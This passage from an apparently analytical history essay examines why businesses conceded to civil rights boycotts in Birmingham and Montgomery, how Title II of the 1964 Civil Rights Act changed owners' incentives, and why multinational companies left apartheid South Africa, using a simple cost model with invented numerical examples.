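The last obstacle was that King would not end the demonstrations while his supporters were in jail. The United Auto Workers lent $300,000 as security for their bail. The loan was in Vann's name, and it took him about seven years to clear it.

None of the businessmen in the room then wanted to announce the settlement. Smyer finally said he would do it if no one else would. He and King held separate press conferences, and Vann and Andrew Young, King's aide, were ready to telephone each other if Smyer or King said something the other side could not accept. Even after agreeing to act together, each merchant was afraid that his would be the name people remembered.

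### What the merchants promised

The terms that King announced on May 10 differed somewhat from the written agreement, which Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Truce* reproduces.

| Subject | King's announcement | Written agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting rooms | Desegregated within 90 days | Desegregated within 3 days after demonstrations end |
| Restrooms and drinking fountains | Desegregated within 90 days | Signs removed within 30 days after a court order establishes the city government |
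| Lunch counters | Desegregated within 90 days | A program of desegregation begun within 60 days after the court order |
| Jobs | Black clerks and salesmen hired within 60 days | At least one salesperson or cashier within 60 days after the court order |
| Talks | Resumed within two weeks | A committee on race and employment within 15 days after demonstrations end |

Real Time 1960s' *full agreement reached in birmingham*, a May 9 news report, noted that Black leaders had scaled down their demands and accepted promises instead of immediate action.

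The settlement probably tied most of its dates to the court order because of what Connor had done the previous autumn. If the court had let the old commission serve out its term, the merchants would not have had to take down any restroom signs while Connor could still punish them for it. The courts ruled for the new council, which took office on May 23. Counting from that day, the signs had to come down by June 22, and the stores had to begin desegregating lunch counters by July 22. King's deadline for both was August 8.

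The jobs clause caused trouble almost immediately. Vann remembered it as a promise of at least three clerks in all of downtown. When a questioner in New York asked Shuttlesworth why he had settled for so few, he replied that he had meant three in every store, and by Vann's account the deal "almost came unglued." The deal was strained again when Shuttlesworth's handbills called on pupils to boycott their schools. Vann thought this broke the agreement and telephoned Andrew Young, who flew in from Atlanta and agreed with him. King arrived the same day and talked the pupils into going back to class.

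King had also kept a way to enforce the deal. He told the mass meeting on May 10 that the demonstrations were over but the boycott would continue until the merchants had done what they promised. By his account, they had admitted in private that it was hurting them and planned to move faster than the agreement required. Even if he was exaggerating to encourage his audience, continuing the boycott made sense, because a store that had promised to integrate and then stalled would keep losing Black customers.

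### Bombings and closed accounts

On the evening after the announcement, bombs exploded at the motel where movement leaders had held their press conferences and at the home of King's brother. Riots followed, and President Kennedy put Army units near the city on alert. Art Hanes, the mayor under the old commission, called the businessmen who had negotiated "weak-kneed quisling traitors."

The merchants did not back out, but conceding hurt them more than it had hurt Nashville's merchants, even though Birmingham's had also acted together. Kelly quotes Pizitz as saying that white customers closed thousands of charge accounts and that the stores received many bomb threats. Harvey's store in Nashville had lost 13 accounts. Pizitz borrowed a gun because callers threatened him at home, but he said "nothing terrible happened," and he later returned the gun.

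The numbers aren't strictly comparable, since Pizitz was speaking 60 years later and may have meant several stores, but the difference is large enough to need explaining. Nashville's stores changed quietly, while Birmingham's settlement was national news and a mayor denounced it. White opposition in Birmingham was probably also stronger to begin with. If the merchants' loss from all moving together (S in the inequality above) was this large, they must have expected much more disruption from holding out.

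What the merchants agreed to is clearer than how fully they carried it out. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *African Americans campaign for equal accommodations, Birmingham, Alabama, USA, 1963* gives the campaign five points out of six for achieving its demands, but the achievements it lists are promises with deadlines. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Desegregation Settlement Reached* calls the reforms "limited," and Bhamwiki calls the gains "nominal." The department stores had wanted to remove their signs since 1962, so they could easily keep those promises once Connor was gone. Bhamwiki reports that the stores desegregated their lunch counters at the same time as court-ordered school desegregation, presumably so that opponents would have to resist both at once. Pizitz recalled that white and Black residents began to talk openly across the city only after Klansmen bombed the Sixteenth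 Street Baptist Church that September.

### Lost sales or televised violence

Scholars disagree about why the campaign worked. The sociologist Aldon Morris gives most of the credit to disruption. His *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement* (1999) argues that mass protest made normal business impossible and caused social order in Birmingham to collapse. The historian David Garrow gave more weight to federal intervention. According to Fairclough's *Martin Luther King, Jr. and the Quest for Nonviolent Social Change* (1986), Garrow thought King's strategy came close to provocation. In this view, peaceful marchers drew violence from the police, the news media showed it to the country, and the federal government had to act. Morris doesn't deny that the pictures mattered, so the two differ mainly over which factor mattered most.

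The events of 1962 support Morris's view. The merchants agreed to take down their signs eight months before Connor used police dogs, when they faced only a recent boycott and the prospect of demonstrations. Pizitz said of the 1963 settlement that he wished the merchants had acted because it was right, but that it took "the spur of the economic boycott." Smyer said he was still a segregationist but "not a damn fool." Andrew Young thought that Connor had increased the campaign's impact, but that it would have worked without him.

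Vann, who sat across the table from Young, thought that "the ball game was all over" once the dogs and hoses appeared, partly because of their effect in Birmingham rather than in Washington. Many Black leaders had resented King for marching just as the city was getting a new government. A Black businessman was complaining to Vann about this on the telephone when he saw firemen turn a hose on a little girl, and he hung up. By Vann's account, the whole Black community was behind King after that. The violence therefore strengthened the boycott, and it must also have kept white shoppers out of downtown. Because much of the economic damage in May resulted from Connor's actions, it is difficult to separate the effects of the damage and the violence on the settlement.

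Albany differed from Birmingham in more than its policing. The Albany police avoided brutality, and nearly a year of protest attracted little press attention and brought no immediate results, so people usually cite Albany as evidence that police violence was necessary. But the city commission there also blocked businesses that tried to concede. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Eyes on the Prize; Interview with Burke Marshall*, the federal mediator remembers the Albany movement as splintered and unclear about its aims.

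The argument is easier to settle if we separate the merchants' agreement from the federal law that followed. Lost sales explain well why the merchants wanted to settle, but the merchants had already wanted to in 1962. By May 1963, Connor was about to lose his power over them, and white leaders outside retail had started to help. One of those leaders, Smyer, had changed his mind because of a photograph he saw in newspapers in Tokyo, where he was attending a Rotary convention in 1961. It showed a white mob in Birmingham's bus station beating the Freedom Riders, activists who were challenging segregation on interstate buses. Smyer owned no lunch counter, but his company sold real estate in a city that was becoming notorious abroad. Bad publicity therefore probably mattered to the settlement, mainly because it brought in people whom the boycott hardly affected.

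Publicity and fear of disorder probably mattered more in Washington. King told his supporters that pictures of the dogs had embarrassed Kennedy in the competition with the Soviet Union for influence in Asia and Africa. Kevin Young doubts that the pictures won over the American public, almost two-thirds of which opposed the March on Washington three months later. He emphasizes the 2,062 further protests that the Justice Department counted in 40 states by the end of 1963. Southern Institute's *The Tenth Plague* (2020) argues that civil rights legislation became a national priority only once Black violence seemed possible. The riot in Birmingham came after the merchants' agreement, so it can't explain that settlement, but it may well have influenced Kennedy, who proposed his civil rights bill a month later.

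### What a collective settlement needs

A settlement among rivals is more likely to hold when there are few businesses involved. If each business has a 95 percent chance of keeping the agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is about 74 percent for six stores but less than 1 percent for 100 restaurants. This may partly explain why Mayor Allen's agreements with Atlanta's hotel and restaurant owners repeatedly left them divided, while department and variety stores in several cities managed to act as a group.

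The parties must also be able to check whether the others have complied. Anyone could walk into a Birmingham store and see whether the sign over the drinking fountain was gone. A promise to promote workers without discrimination is much harder to check, and people could dispute even the number of clerks because the negotiators had not specified whether they meant per store or in total. In the payoff table, an owner who can't tell whether his rival has integrated must rely on his own estimate of p, and he may hold out or cheat if he thinks p is low.

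A large competitor outside the agreement can also ruin it by taking the white customers who object to desegregation. The agreements in Nashville and Huntsville evidently survived a few small holdouts, but a big segregated department store would have been a greater threat because shoppers could have bought nearly everything there. The movement could keep boycotting any downtown store that stayed out, but suburban stores faced no pressure to join, so merchants could do less about them.

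Birmingham's 1962 agreement failed despite these conditions. It had few parties and no important holdout, and compliance was easy to see, but an official could punish all the stores together. The 1963 agreement survived largely because that official was losing his office. Marshall came to think that persuading owners to desegregate did not work in general. He wanted a law that applied to all of them, so that nobody could gain an advantage by breaking an agreement.

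## When the law forbids or compels a concession

A law like the one Burke Marshall wanted would compel owners to make a concession they resisted. Southern officials had also used the law to stop businesses from making concessions they were willing to make.

A law that forbids a concession adds to its cost. Let L be the penalty an owner expects for breaking the law, after allowing for the chance that nobody enforces it. With D as the disruption cost and C as the concession cost, he concedes only when

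D > C + L

A law that requires the concession instead adds a penalty, F, to the cost of refusing, so he concedes when

D + F > C

It probably also lowers C, because his rivals have to make the same change.

Some segregation laws made concessions more expensive. *Martin Luther King's Constitution* (Randall Kennedy, 1989), a legal history of the Montgomery bus boycott, quotes a city ordinance that required restaurants serving both races in one room to build a solid partition at least seven feet high and give each side its own street entrance.

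### The bus company's losses

Montgomery City Lines, a private firm, held a franchise, or official permission, to run the buses in Montgomery, Alabama. About 70 percent of its riders were Black. Black residents began boycotting the buses on December 5, 1955, four days after police arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat. About 90 percent of Black riders stayed away, so the company lost roughly 63 percent of its passengers.

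The Montgomery bus company tried to save money by suspending service over Christmas and running fewer buses afterward. Walton (1956) argues in *The Walking City, a History of the Montgomery Boycott* that cutting routes in Black neighborhoods did more to unite the movement than anything before it, because residents could no longer ride even if they wanted to.

Montgomery City Lines told the city commission on January 3, 1956, that it was losing as much as 22 cents a mile and would shut down unless fares doubled, according to the King Institute's *Montgomery City Lines faces shutdown; fare increase approved*. The commission approved an increase the next day. The New Pittsburgh Courier reported a new adult fare of 15 cents, apparently up from 10.

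That fare increase could not have covered the loss. Even if none of the remaining passengers had quit over the price, 37 percent of the old ridership paying one and a half times the old fare would have brought in only about 56 percent of the old revenue. According to the Alabama Department of Archives and History, the company's monthly reports show drastic drops in revenue and mileage from December 1955.

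About four-fifths of the remaining passengers would have been white, so the fare increase made white riders pay part of the cost of the boycott. The threat to shut down also suggests that a firm may close if it can't afford to hold out and isn't free to concede, an option the simple inequality leaves out.

### A seating plan already in use

The Montgomery Improvement Association, which organized the boycott, at first asked for courteous drivers, Black drivers on mostly Black routes, and a different seating plan, but not for an end to segregation. Under the plan, Black passengers would fill the bus from the back and white passengers from the front, with no seats reserved for either. Black passengers would no longer have to stand beside empty seats that the company kept for whites.

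Other Southern cities already seated passengers this way. Jo Ann Robinson of the Women's Political Council, a Black civic group, named Atlanta, Macon, Savannah and Mobile in a letter to the mayor quoted in the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Episode 9, Season 3*. Mobile was the most relevant example because it was also in Alabama and its buses were also run by National City Lines, the Montgomery company's parent, according to records at Georgia State University Library. The parent company therefore had good evidence that the plan would cost it little.

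The Montgomery bus company's lawyer, Jack Crenshaw, nevertheless insisted that the law forbade the plan. State law required "equal but separate accommodations" on each vehicle and required the person in charge to assign passengers to the section for their race. Randall Kennedy points out that this wording did not rule out a dividing line that moved as the bus filled. Segregationists objected that a bus full of Black passengers might empty unevenly and leave only scattered seats for whites. The association replied that its members would move back to fill the gaps, but the company and the city did not accept this.

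The law doesn't explain the company's other refusals. No segregation statute stopped the company from disciplining rude drivers, but Crenshaw would not admit there was a problem with them. He also said the company did not expect to hire any Black drivers. He warned that if it granted the demands, Black residents would "go about boasting of a victory" over white people. His legal argument therefore seems to have been partly a cover for opposing any concession.

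Randall Kennedy thinks the dispute might have ended very differently if the company had used a lawyer other than Crenshaw, since at least one of the three city commissioners appears to have favored a compromise on seating. Crenshaw told the protesters that if they disliked the law, they should try to change it. In February 1956, they filed a federal lawsuit challenging it. When the company rejected a plan that kept the races apart, it helped turn a dispute over seating rules into an attack on segregation itself.

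### The company tries to concede

By April, the company wanted the law requiring segregated seating changed. Its president said, "We would be tickled if the law were changed." On April 23, the Supreme Court dismissed a South Carolina bus company's appeal in *Flemming*, in which a lower court had ruled segregated seating unconstitutional and let a Black passenger sue for damages. The King Institute's *Supreme Court affirms Flemming; King states boycott will continue* reports that Montgomery City Lines then told its drivers they could no longer enforce segregation.

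The company said that it had "no choice" because passengers could now sue it. Randall Kennedy doubts that the danger was real, since all-white juries were unlikely to award much, and suspects that the company wanted a face-saving way to give in. He is probably right, because in December the company had said that Alabama law forbade a seating plan already in use in Mobile. In April, it said that federal law required a change that no court had yet ordered in Alabama, and Crenshaw resigned. The company's losses explain its reversal better than the legal developments do.

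City and state officials responded with threats. Commissioner Clyde Sellers said the police would arrest drivers who allowed desegregated seating, and the head of the Alabama Public Service Commission warned the parent company to follow state policy or "suffer the consequences." The King Institute's *Refusal to enforce segregation may jeopardize Montgomery City Lines* reports that the parent company promised to stand behind any driver the police arrested, and that the mayor and Sellers hinted they might revoke the franchise.

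The city then sued the bus company. On May 9, 16 days into the company's new policy, a state judge ordered it to resume enforcing segregation, and the company said it would comply, according to the King Institute's *Judge Walter B. Jones orders Montgomery City Lines to enforce segregation*.

A company can weigh a fine for conceding against the losses from a boycott, but losing its franchise would end its business in the city. Suppose a bus company expects a boycott to cost it another $120,000 and values its franchise at $500,000. If conceding carried a one-in-four chance of losing the franchise, the expected penalty (L) would be $125,000, enough to keep the company from conceding even if conceding had no other cost.

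The attempt did not end the boycott either. King said the boycott would continue, which was sensible because the police were threatening to arrest passengers who sat with people of another race. A firm gets little relief from offering a concession it may not be able to deliver.

Montgomery City Lines was an accommodator if judged by the Mobile plan alone, with a high disruption cost and a low concession cost. The officials' threats made it a vacillator, and it behaved like one when it refused, tried to concede and then backed down. Laws against a concession do not always have this effect. During an earlier Montgomery boycott, from 1900 to 1902, a private streetcar company temporarily ignored the city's segregation ordinance. It must have expected the penalty to be smaller than its losses from the boycott.

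### Officials with little to lose

The bus company suffered most of the financial damage, but the city commissioners controlled the concession. Few of the boycotters could vote against the commissioners. In 1960, only 9.1 percent of voting-age Black residents in Montgomery County were registered to vote, compared with 46.1 percent of white residents. Giving in could have angered a large part of the white electorate. In February 1956, 12,000 white people attended a rally of the Citizens' Council, which all three commissioners had joined. The commissioners were therefore resisters, even while the bus company was trying to settle.

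Pressure on the bus company could still have affected the city commissioners indirectly. A shutdown would have left white riders without buses, which may be why the commission approved the fare increase within a day. But Randall Kennedy concludes that the boycott by itself won no substantial concession from the city.

Albany, Georgia, had the same problem several years later. Biggs and Andrews report that businesses there wanted to settle, but the city commission stopped them. Looking only at whether those businesses desegregated would miss that protest had made their owners willing to settle.

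Some local governments did not interfere. Andrews and Gaby describe a mayor of Fayetteville, North Carolina, who favored desegregation but thought the choice belonged to each business and would not force any of them. Luders's rule for businesses applies best in cases like this, where the owners make the decision.

In Montgomery, the federal courts removed the legal barrier. The King Institute's *Browder v. Gayle, 352 U.S. 903* lists Montgomery City Lines among the defendants in the protesters' lawsuit, alongside the mayor and the police chief. On June 5, 1956, a three-judge panel ruled two to one that the laws requiring segregated buses were unconstitutional. The panel suspended its order while the city appealed. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling on November 13. The city received the official papers on December 20, and King and other leaders rode near the front of a bus the next morning.

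On the day of the Supreme Court's decision, a state judge banned the car pools that had carried boycotters to work for most of the year. Randall Kennedy thinks the boycott could probably not have lasted much longer without them, and he credits mainly the lawsuit with desegregating the buses. He seems right, because the boycott had already changed the company's position, but that change was useless until a higher court overruled the city. The lawsuit rested on the riders' own experience of the segregation laws and could probably have succeeded without a boycott.

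Removing a law against integration doesn't oblige anyone to integrate. The judges in *Browder* struck down laws that forced bus companies to segregate, but a restaurant owner could still turn away Black diners by choice. Even repeal did not always leave willing owners free to integrate. In March 1960, a week after Montgomery repealed its rules on segregated restaurants, police arrested 16 people of both races for eating together in a Black-owned restaurant.

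### Why voluntary desegregation stalled

In 1963, the Kennedy administration tried to persuade business owners to desegregate without a law. Andrews and Gaby report that its meetings had included 1,558 civic leaders, 134 business executives and 23 governors by the end of the year. The president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to all its members in support of desegregation, and the National Restaurant Association sent a similar appeal.

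The campaign had stalled by November, with "virtually no breakthroughs" since mid-October, according to a Justice Department memo that Wright quotes. He attributes the memo to Louis Oberdorfer, an assistant attorney general, but his footnote lists Burke Marshall as the author. The memo described a "curious patchwork pattern" of integrated and segregated businesses, which was making matters worse because owners who had integrated resented those who had not, and existing agreements were at risk of collapse.

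The cost model offers one explanation for the stall. The owners who lost most from protest and least from conceding had presumably settled first. The rest had more to lose from integrating or less to lose from pickets, so the methods that worked on Woolworth's might not work on them.

The pressure was also weakening. The Justice Department counted 978 demonstrations in the 80 days up to August 8 and 2,062 between mid-May and the end of the year. The average was about 86 a week up to August 8 and at most about 52 a week afterward. The later protests may have been larger or longer, but an owner who had held out through July had some reason to think the worst was over.

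The president's civil rights bill, which Congress had been considering since June, may have slowed voluntary change. In November, an owner had little reason to integrate before his competitors. If he expected the bill to pass, he could wait and integrate when they did, and if he expected it to fail, he might never have to.

Officials knew that persuasion and legislation seemed to conflict. They defended doing both, arguing that Congress might not pass a strong law, that voluntary change would relieve some of the tension, and that cities that desegregated early would show others it could be done. But by the end of the year, the department was citing the 31 percent of Southern cities without progress as proof that the country needed a law.

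### Why national chains preferred a uniform rule

The national drugstore and variety-store chains had their own reasons to want a law requiring desegregation. Wright reports that they privately told the administration that limited desegregation would prolong the uncertainty and could put stores that complied at a disadvantage. By 1964, nearly every state outside the South had a law against discrimination in public accommodations, and no Southern state had come close to passing one. A chain with stores in both regions therefore had a clear rule in most states but had to negotiate city by city in the rest.

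A chain that had already desegregated had the most to gain from a general law. Suppose it has 100 Southern lunch counters, each losing $100 in weekly sales to segregated competitors. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for ingredients, it loses $4,000 a week, or $208,000 a year. The chain would recover much of this under a law that also covered its competitors, and it has already made the change the law would require.

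Holdouts could also hurt businesses that had already settled by prolonging protests. In July 1963, Attorney General Robert Kennedy met the Business Council, a group of leading executives. Its head, Frederick Kappel of AT&T, afterward wrote to members that, in Kennedy's view, there had been a good deal of progress, but enough individual refusals remained to "keep the pot boiling." If one restaurant's refusal brought marchers downtown, the integrated department store next door could lose shoppers too. The store's owner then had an interest in making the restaurant integrate, but no power to do so.

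### What Title II required

President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act on July 2, 1964. Title II banned discrimination by race, color, religion or national origin in hotels, restaurants, lunch counters, gas stations, theaters and similar places. It exempted private clubs and small lodging houses where the owner lived and rented out no more than five rooms. Title II probably did not cover ordinary shops unless they contained a covered business such as a lunch counter, although Wright notes that most Americans assume all shops are covered.

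The penalties under Title II were mild. A customer who was refused service could ask a court to order the business to stop discriminating, and the judge could make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, but the law did not provide for damages. The attorney general could also sue where there was a pattern of resistance. An owner who lost mostly just had to comply with the law. A business that ignored a court order could be held in contempt.

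This kind of law works only if owners believe that refusing will gain them little time. The restaurant owner in the invented town feared losing $60,000 by integrating. Suppose the law covers all his competitors, so he expects to lose only $10,000, from customers who stop eating out. If he refuses to obey, pickets will cost him $5,000 and a lawsuit $8,000, and he will still lose the $10,000 once a court orders him to integrate.

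But he may also gain customers while he waits, because his is now the only segregated dining room in town. If these customers spend an extra $1,000 a week, he earns an extra $400 a week and recovers the $13,000 in protest and legal costs after 32.5 weeks. So he does better to obey at once if he expects a court order within six months, and to refuse if he expects to hold out for a year. Even a law with weak penalties can be enough to make him comply if the boycott is effective or the lawsuit is quick.

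### What the Supreme Court settled

An owner might also have refused, hoping that the Supreme Court would strike the law down as it had struck down Congress's 1875 ban on such discrimination. In the early 1960s, the Court repeatedly overturned the convictions of sit-in protesters on narrow grounds, without deciding whether the Constitution itself required private businesses to serve everyone. Wright cites research by the legal scholar Christopher Schmidt on a draft opinion that concluded the Constitution did not. Support for the draft collapsed after the Senate approved the civil rights bill.

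Congress based Title II largely on its power to regulate commerce between states, and the Supreme Court upheld this approach in two unanimous decisions on December 14, 1964. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States*, the owner of a 216-room motel wanted to keep refusing Black guests. About three-quarters of his guests came from outside Georgia. The Court found that discrimination by such businesses made it harder for Black people to travel, so Congress could forbid it.

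*Katzenbach v. McClung* was the harder case because it concerned Ollie's Barbecue, a family restaurant in Birmingham with no comparable trade from travelers. It sold takeout food to Black customers but would not seat them. In the year before the law passed, it bought about $150,000 of food, 46 percent of which was meat that its local supplier had obtained from outside Alabama. The Court ruled that this was enough for the law to apply because, although one restaurant's purchases might be trivial, discrimination by many such restaurants together could reduce trade between states.

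A lower court had concluded that Ollie's would lose a substantial amount of business if it had to serve Black diners. If that was correct, the owners faced a real cost, and the ruling did not remove all of it. But the ruling gave local restaurants much less hope of avoiding the law by arguing that their customers were local, so other owners had less to gain from waiting for a court to rule in their favor.

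### Who complied and who held out

Civil rights groups began testing businesses within minutes of the signing. Morrison's, the largest cafeteria chain in the South, announced that it would serve Black customers "rather than buck the Federal Government." It could give white customers this explanation without defending integration or admitting that protesters had won. The law gave businesses an excuse as well as a reason to comply. Merchants who had integrated under voluntary agreements had no such excuse.

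The legal cover helped even owners who disliked the law. Andrews and Gaby report that the Fayetteville Area Restaurant Association agreed to obey the act despite not supporting it, and that several more local institutions then desegregated. The association's decision probably also reassured its members that their competitors would obey.

The Justice Department brought 93 cases in the first three years, and private parties also filed many suits. The department had been tracking 560 cities, so it brought about one case for every six. Most businesses must therefore have complied without a federal lawsuit, though some may have done so only because they saw a neighbor sued.

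Owners in small towns without sit-ins may have resisted because they had not seen nearby stores integrate safely and still feared doing so. Alternatively, activists may have avoided these towns because white opposition was stronger there, in which case earlier protests might not have helped. Title II also gave compliant owners little protection from mobs like the one at the Leflore Theatre.

Resistance also lasted longer at bowling alleys and skating rinks, where customers mixed socially. By the early 1970s, most new cases concerned places like these. Judges eventually applied Title II to almost all such places, even where the link to interstate commerce was remote or absent. Complaints fell, and the attorney general's annual report last included a section on Title II in 1977.

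### How protest against businesses helped produce the law

Andrews and Gaby argue that the movement influenced Congress and the White House indirectly. Most protesters were trying to change local businesses, not to pass a federal law. But each dispute also created work for the Justice Department, whose officials traveled from city to city to mediate. Andrews and Gaby interpret the administration's papers as showing that officials changed their minds because of how widespread and disruptive the protests were, how long they seemed likely to last, and how legitimate the grievances appeared.

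The timing supports this. Roy Wilkins, the head of the NAACP, described 1962 as perhaps the movement's lowest point under Kennedy. In February 1963, the president spoke of racial equality in moral terms but still proposed only modest legislation. By one estimate, there were 758 demonstrations and more than 13,000 arrests in ten weeks that spring. During the Birmingham crisis, Robert Kennedy studied a map with pins marking new trouble spots and concluded that the government could no longer deal with them one at a time. In June, the president asked for a strong law.

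Internal memos are better evidence than counts of official activity because they show officials connecting the protests to their decisions. The counts are also mixed. From 1962 to 1963, presidential statements on race rose from 6 to 22 and congressional hearings rose from 17 to 25, but presidential speeches on the subject fell from 8 to 2. However, some memos were preparation for meetings where officials wanted to frighten business leaders into acting, so they may overstate how inevitable further protest seemed.

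Other historians give Birmingham most of the credit. Clay Risen argues that without King's campaign there, Robert Kennedy and his advisers could not have persuaded the president to submit the bill. Andrews and Gaby accept that Birmingham mattered but think officials were responding to the whole wave of protests. The two explanations are hard to separate because Birmingham was part of that wave and probably encouraged some of the later protests. The president referred to events "in Birmingham and elsewhere."

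The argument explains why Kennedy proposed a strong law better than it explains why Congress passed one. Andrews and Gaby acknowledge that they leave out much of the following year, including Kennedy's assassination and Johnson's skill in getting the bill through Congress. Pressure on businesses may also have helped overcome opposition to the bill.

Young and Schwartz (2014), in *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence*, argue that movements can win legislation by targeting the corporations and institutions that oppose it. If protest makes these opponents less able or less willing to fight a reform, politicians face less pressure to block it. Their evidence is five cases in which mass pressure on such institutions contributed to a change in government policy. The cases were chosen to show that this can happen, so they don't establish how often it does. Still, the argument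 explains why a movement might picket a company when its goal is a law.

The House debate on Title II fits this account well. Wright notes that businesses organized almost no opposition and that the House rejected every attempt to weaken the title. Merchants in most large cities had already desegregated at least partly, so they had little reason to spend money defending a right to segregate that they no longer used.

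### When firms ask for regulation

A stronger claim is that firms under pressure will lobby for the regulation themselves. The best example from this period is the chains that privately told the administration about the drawbacks of partial desegregation. The appeals from the Chamber of Commerce and the National Restaurant Association are weaker evidence, because these groups asked their members to desegregate, not to support the bill. A business leader might even have hoped that voluntary progress would make a law unnecessary.

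Montgomery City Lines went further than most firms when it defended its desegregation policy in court against the city. It did so only after months of heavy losses, and it wanted to be free of a law rather than subject to a new one. Its conduct still shows that a firm can turn against a law it has helped to enforce when that law prevents it from ending a boycott.

A firm is most likely to ask for regulation when it has already made the concession or expects to have to, and its competitors have not. The law then costs it little and takes away its rivals' advantage. A whites-only restaurant in a town without protests had reason to oppose a desegregation law, which would force it to make a concession that no movement had won. When a movement puts pressure on only part of an industry, the firms under pressure may therefore ask for regulation while the rest oppose it.

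## Multinational companies and the campaign against apartheid

Merchants in the American South sold to the people boycotting them, in towns where shoppers could see the pickets. South Africa is a harder test of Luders's rule because campaigners asked multinational companies to give up operations thousands of miles from most of the protests. Apartheid was the system of laws by which South Africa's white minority ruled from 1948 until the early 1990s, denying the Black majority a vote and separating the races in housing, schools and work. Campaigners argued that foreign companies kept the system going with their capital and technology, and demanded that the companies leave.

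*The South African Disconnection* (1988), a report by the Anti-Apartheid Movement, a British campaign group, cites a United Nations count of 1,068 foreign companies in South Africa in 1984, of which 406 were American and 364 were British.

### Pressure at a distance

American students and churches had little power over factories in South Africa, so they pressured the parent companies at home. Their best-known method was divestment, in which universities and pension funds sell their shares in companies doing business there. Ngassam (1992), in *An Examination of Stock Market Reactions to U.S. Corporate Divestitures*, reports that 19 states, 63 cities and 114 colleges and universities did so between 1984 and 1986.

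Divestment costs a company less than it seems to, because another investor buys the shares and the company's sales and profits stay the same. Kaempfer, Lehman and Lowenberg (1987), in *Divestment, investment sanctions, and disinvestment*, call the link between divestment and corporate exit "tenuous" because companies active in South Africa did not seem to suffer when investors sold their shares. Investors who kept their shares could file a shareholder resolution, a proposal that shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. Few resolutions pass, but managers have to answer them in public.

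Purchasing bans reduced revenue directly. By 1987, more than 50 cities and counties refused to buy from companies that did business in South Africa. Ngassam reports that a Los Angeles authority kept Fluor from bidding on a multimillion-dollar construction contract, and that Xerox reportedly lost sales to local governments. Many African governments had similar bans. Kaempfer and colleagues doubted that divestment did much, but thought purchasing bans did affect companies. They cite the investment bank Salomon, which left South Africa partly because it risked losing its business selling cities' bonds.

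Consumers could also boycott a company themselves. British students avoided Barclays, which had a large South African bank, and its share of the student market fell from 27 percent to 17 percent between 1983 and 1985. Students have little money, but many people keep their first bank for decades, so Barclays probably stood to lose far more than its student business at the time.

Foreign banks had a different kind of leverage, because South Africa depended on their loans. In 1985 the banks stopped renewing many of these loans, and the South African government froze repayments. According to the Congressional Research Service (1987), President Reagan tried to stop a strong sanctions bill in Congress by renewing his own limited sanctions and appointing a Black ambassador to South Africa. Congress overrode his veto, and the bill became law on October 2, 1986. It banned new American investment in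 South Africa but did not order companies already there to leave.

### What it cost to stay and to leave

Most American companies had little to lose in South Africa. In Ngassam's sample of 63 companies that left, 43 held about 1 percent or less of their assets there. Companies with more at stake may have been less willing to leave, so the sample probably understates the typical share. British companies as a group depended on the country more, drawing 4.2 percent of their foreign earnings from it in 1986.

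Leaving didn't mean losing the whole value of the business, because a company could usually sell it. Let V be what the South African subsidiary is worth to its parent, M the money the parent gets for it, and K the value of any business it continues to do with the new owner. The concession cost is then

C = V − M − K

Suppose an American equipment maker sells $4 billion of goods a year, including $40 million in South Africa, where it earns $2 million. It values its South African subsidiary at $16 million, but several competitors are selling theirs at the same time, so the best local offer is $10 million. South Africa also made departing investors convert their money at a special exchange rate, which by 1988 was about 25 percent worse than the ordinary one. The company takes home $7.5 million, so a complete break costs it $8.5 million. If it can keep supplying parts and collecting royalties,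 together worth $5 million, the cost of leaving falls to $3.5 million.

Now suppose that cities with purchasing bans normally buy $60 million of the company's equipment a year, and that it expects to lose a quarter of those sales. If it keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, the bans cost it $3 million a year. If the company expects the bans to last four years, its disruption cost is $12 million, and it should leave even if it has to cut all ties. If it expects them to last only two years, its disruption cost is $6 million. It should then refuse to cut all ties but agree to sell the subsidiary and keep supplying it, as long as the cities accept this as leaving.

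These figures exclude managers' time, which is hard to price. One American executive complained in 1985 that South Africa brought in 10 percent of the company's profits but took up 50 percent of its boardroom time. That was probably an exaggeration, but a subsidiary that earns $2 million a year can become a nuisance even if it takes up little of the board's time.

### When the companies left

The Anti-Apartheid Movement counted the companies that sold all their South African investments.

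| Period | American companies | British companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 40 | 6 |
| 1986 | 50 | 14 |
| 1987 | 54 | 39 |
| January to March 1988 | 8 | 2 |

The American figures understate how quickly the pace increased, because fewer companies remained each year. If we work backward from the 157 left at the end of 1987 and ignore any new arrivals, about 13 percent of the American companies in South Africa left in 1985, 19 percent in 1986 and 26 percent in 1987.

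The first US companies to leave South Africa were mostly small. The Christian Science Monitor's *US companies edging out of South Africa* reported in 1986 that only four of the companies that left in 1985 had 500 or more employees. A researcher who tracked the exits said that for small companies already struggling to make a profit, political pressure made the situation "seem hopeless." The cost model predicts this order, since a company loses little by giving up an unprofitable subsidiary.

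South Africa's economy had been weakening for years before the companies left. By the Anti-Apartheid Movement's figures, annual growth averaged 6 percent in the 1960s but only about 0.5 percent from 1982 to 1986. The annual return on foreign capital fell from 15 percent in 1967 to almost nothing by 1984. The campaigners acknowledged that this gave companies less to lose by leaving, but argued that companies usually respond to a recession by cutting back rather than selling everything. The campaigners had an obvious interest in crediting their own campaign.

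Comparing companies from different countries is a better test, because they all faced the same South African economy. In 1985, about 10 percent of the American companies in the United Nations count left, compared with less than 2 percent of the British ones. The strong dollar may explain some of the gap, since it reduced the value of South African profits to American owners. But campaigners also pressed American companies harder, through universities, city halls and state legislatures. West German and Swiss companies had hardly begun to leave by early 1988, and campaigners described pressure as strongest in Britain and the United States. A weak economy alone would not explain these differences.

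The recession and the protests are compatible explanations, because the protests raised the disruption cost while the recession lowered the concession cost. If the invented equipment maker's South African profits halve, the subsidiary might be worth $8 million to the company and sell for $3.75 million. A complete break then costs $4.25 million instead of $8.5 million, and two years of purchasing bans are enough to make the company leave.

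The debt freeze of 1985 probably had a similar effect, because it made investors doubt that the economy would recover. Barclays left in 1986, and another British bank, Standard Chartered, followed in 1987. Many smaller companies took these departures as a sign of poor prospects and of the campaign's strength, which may help explain why British exits rose so sharply in 1987.

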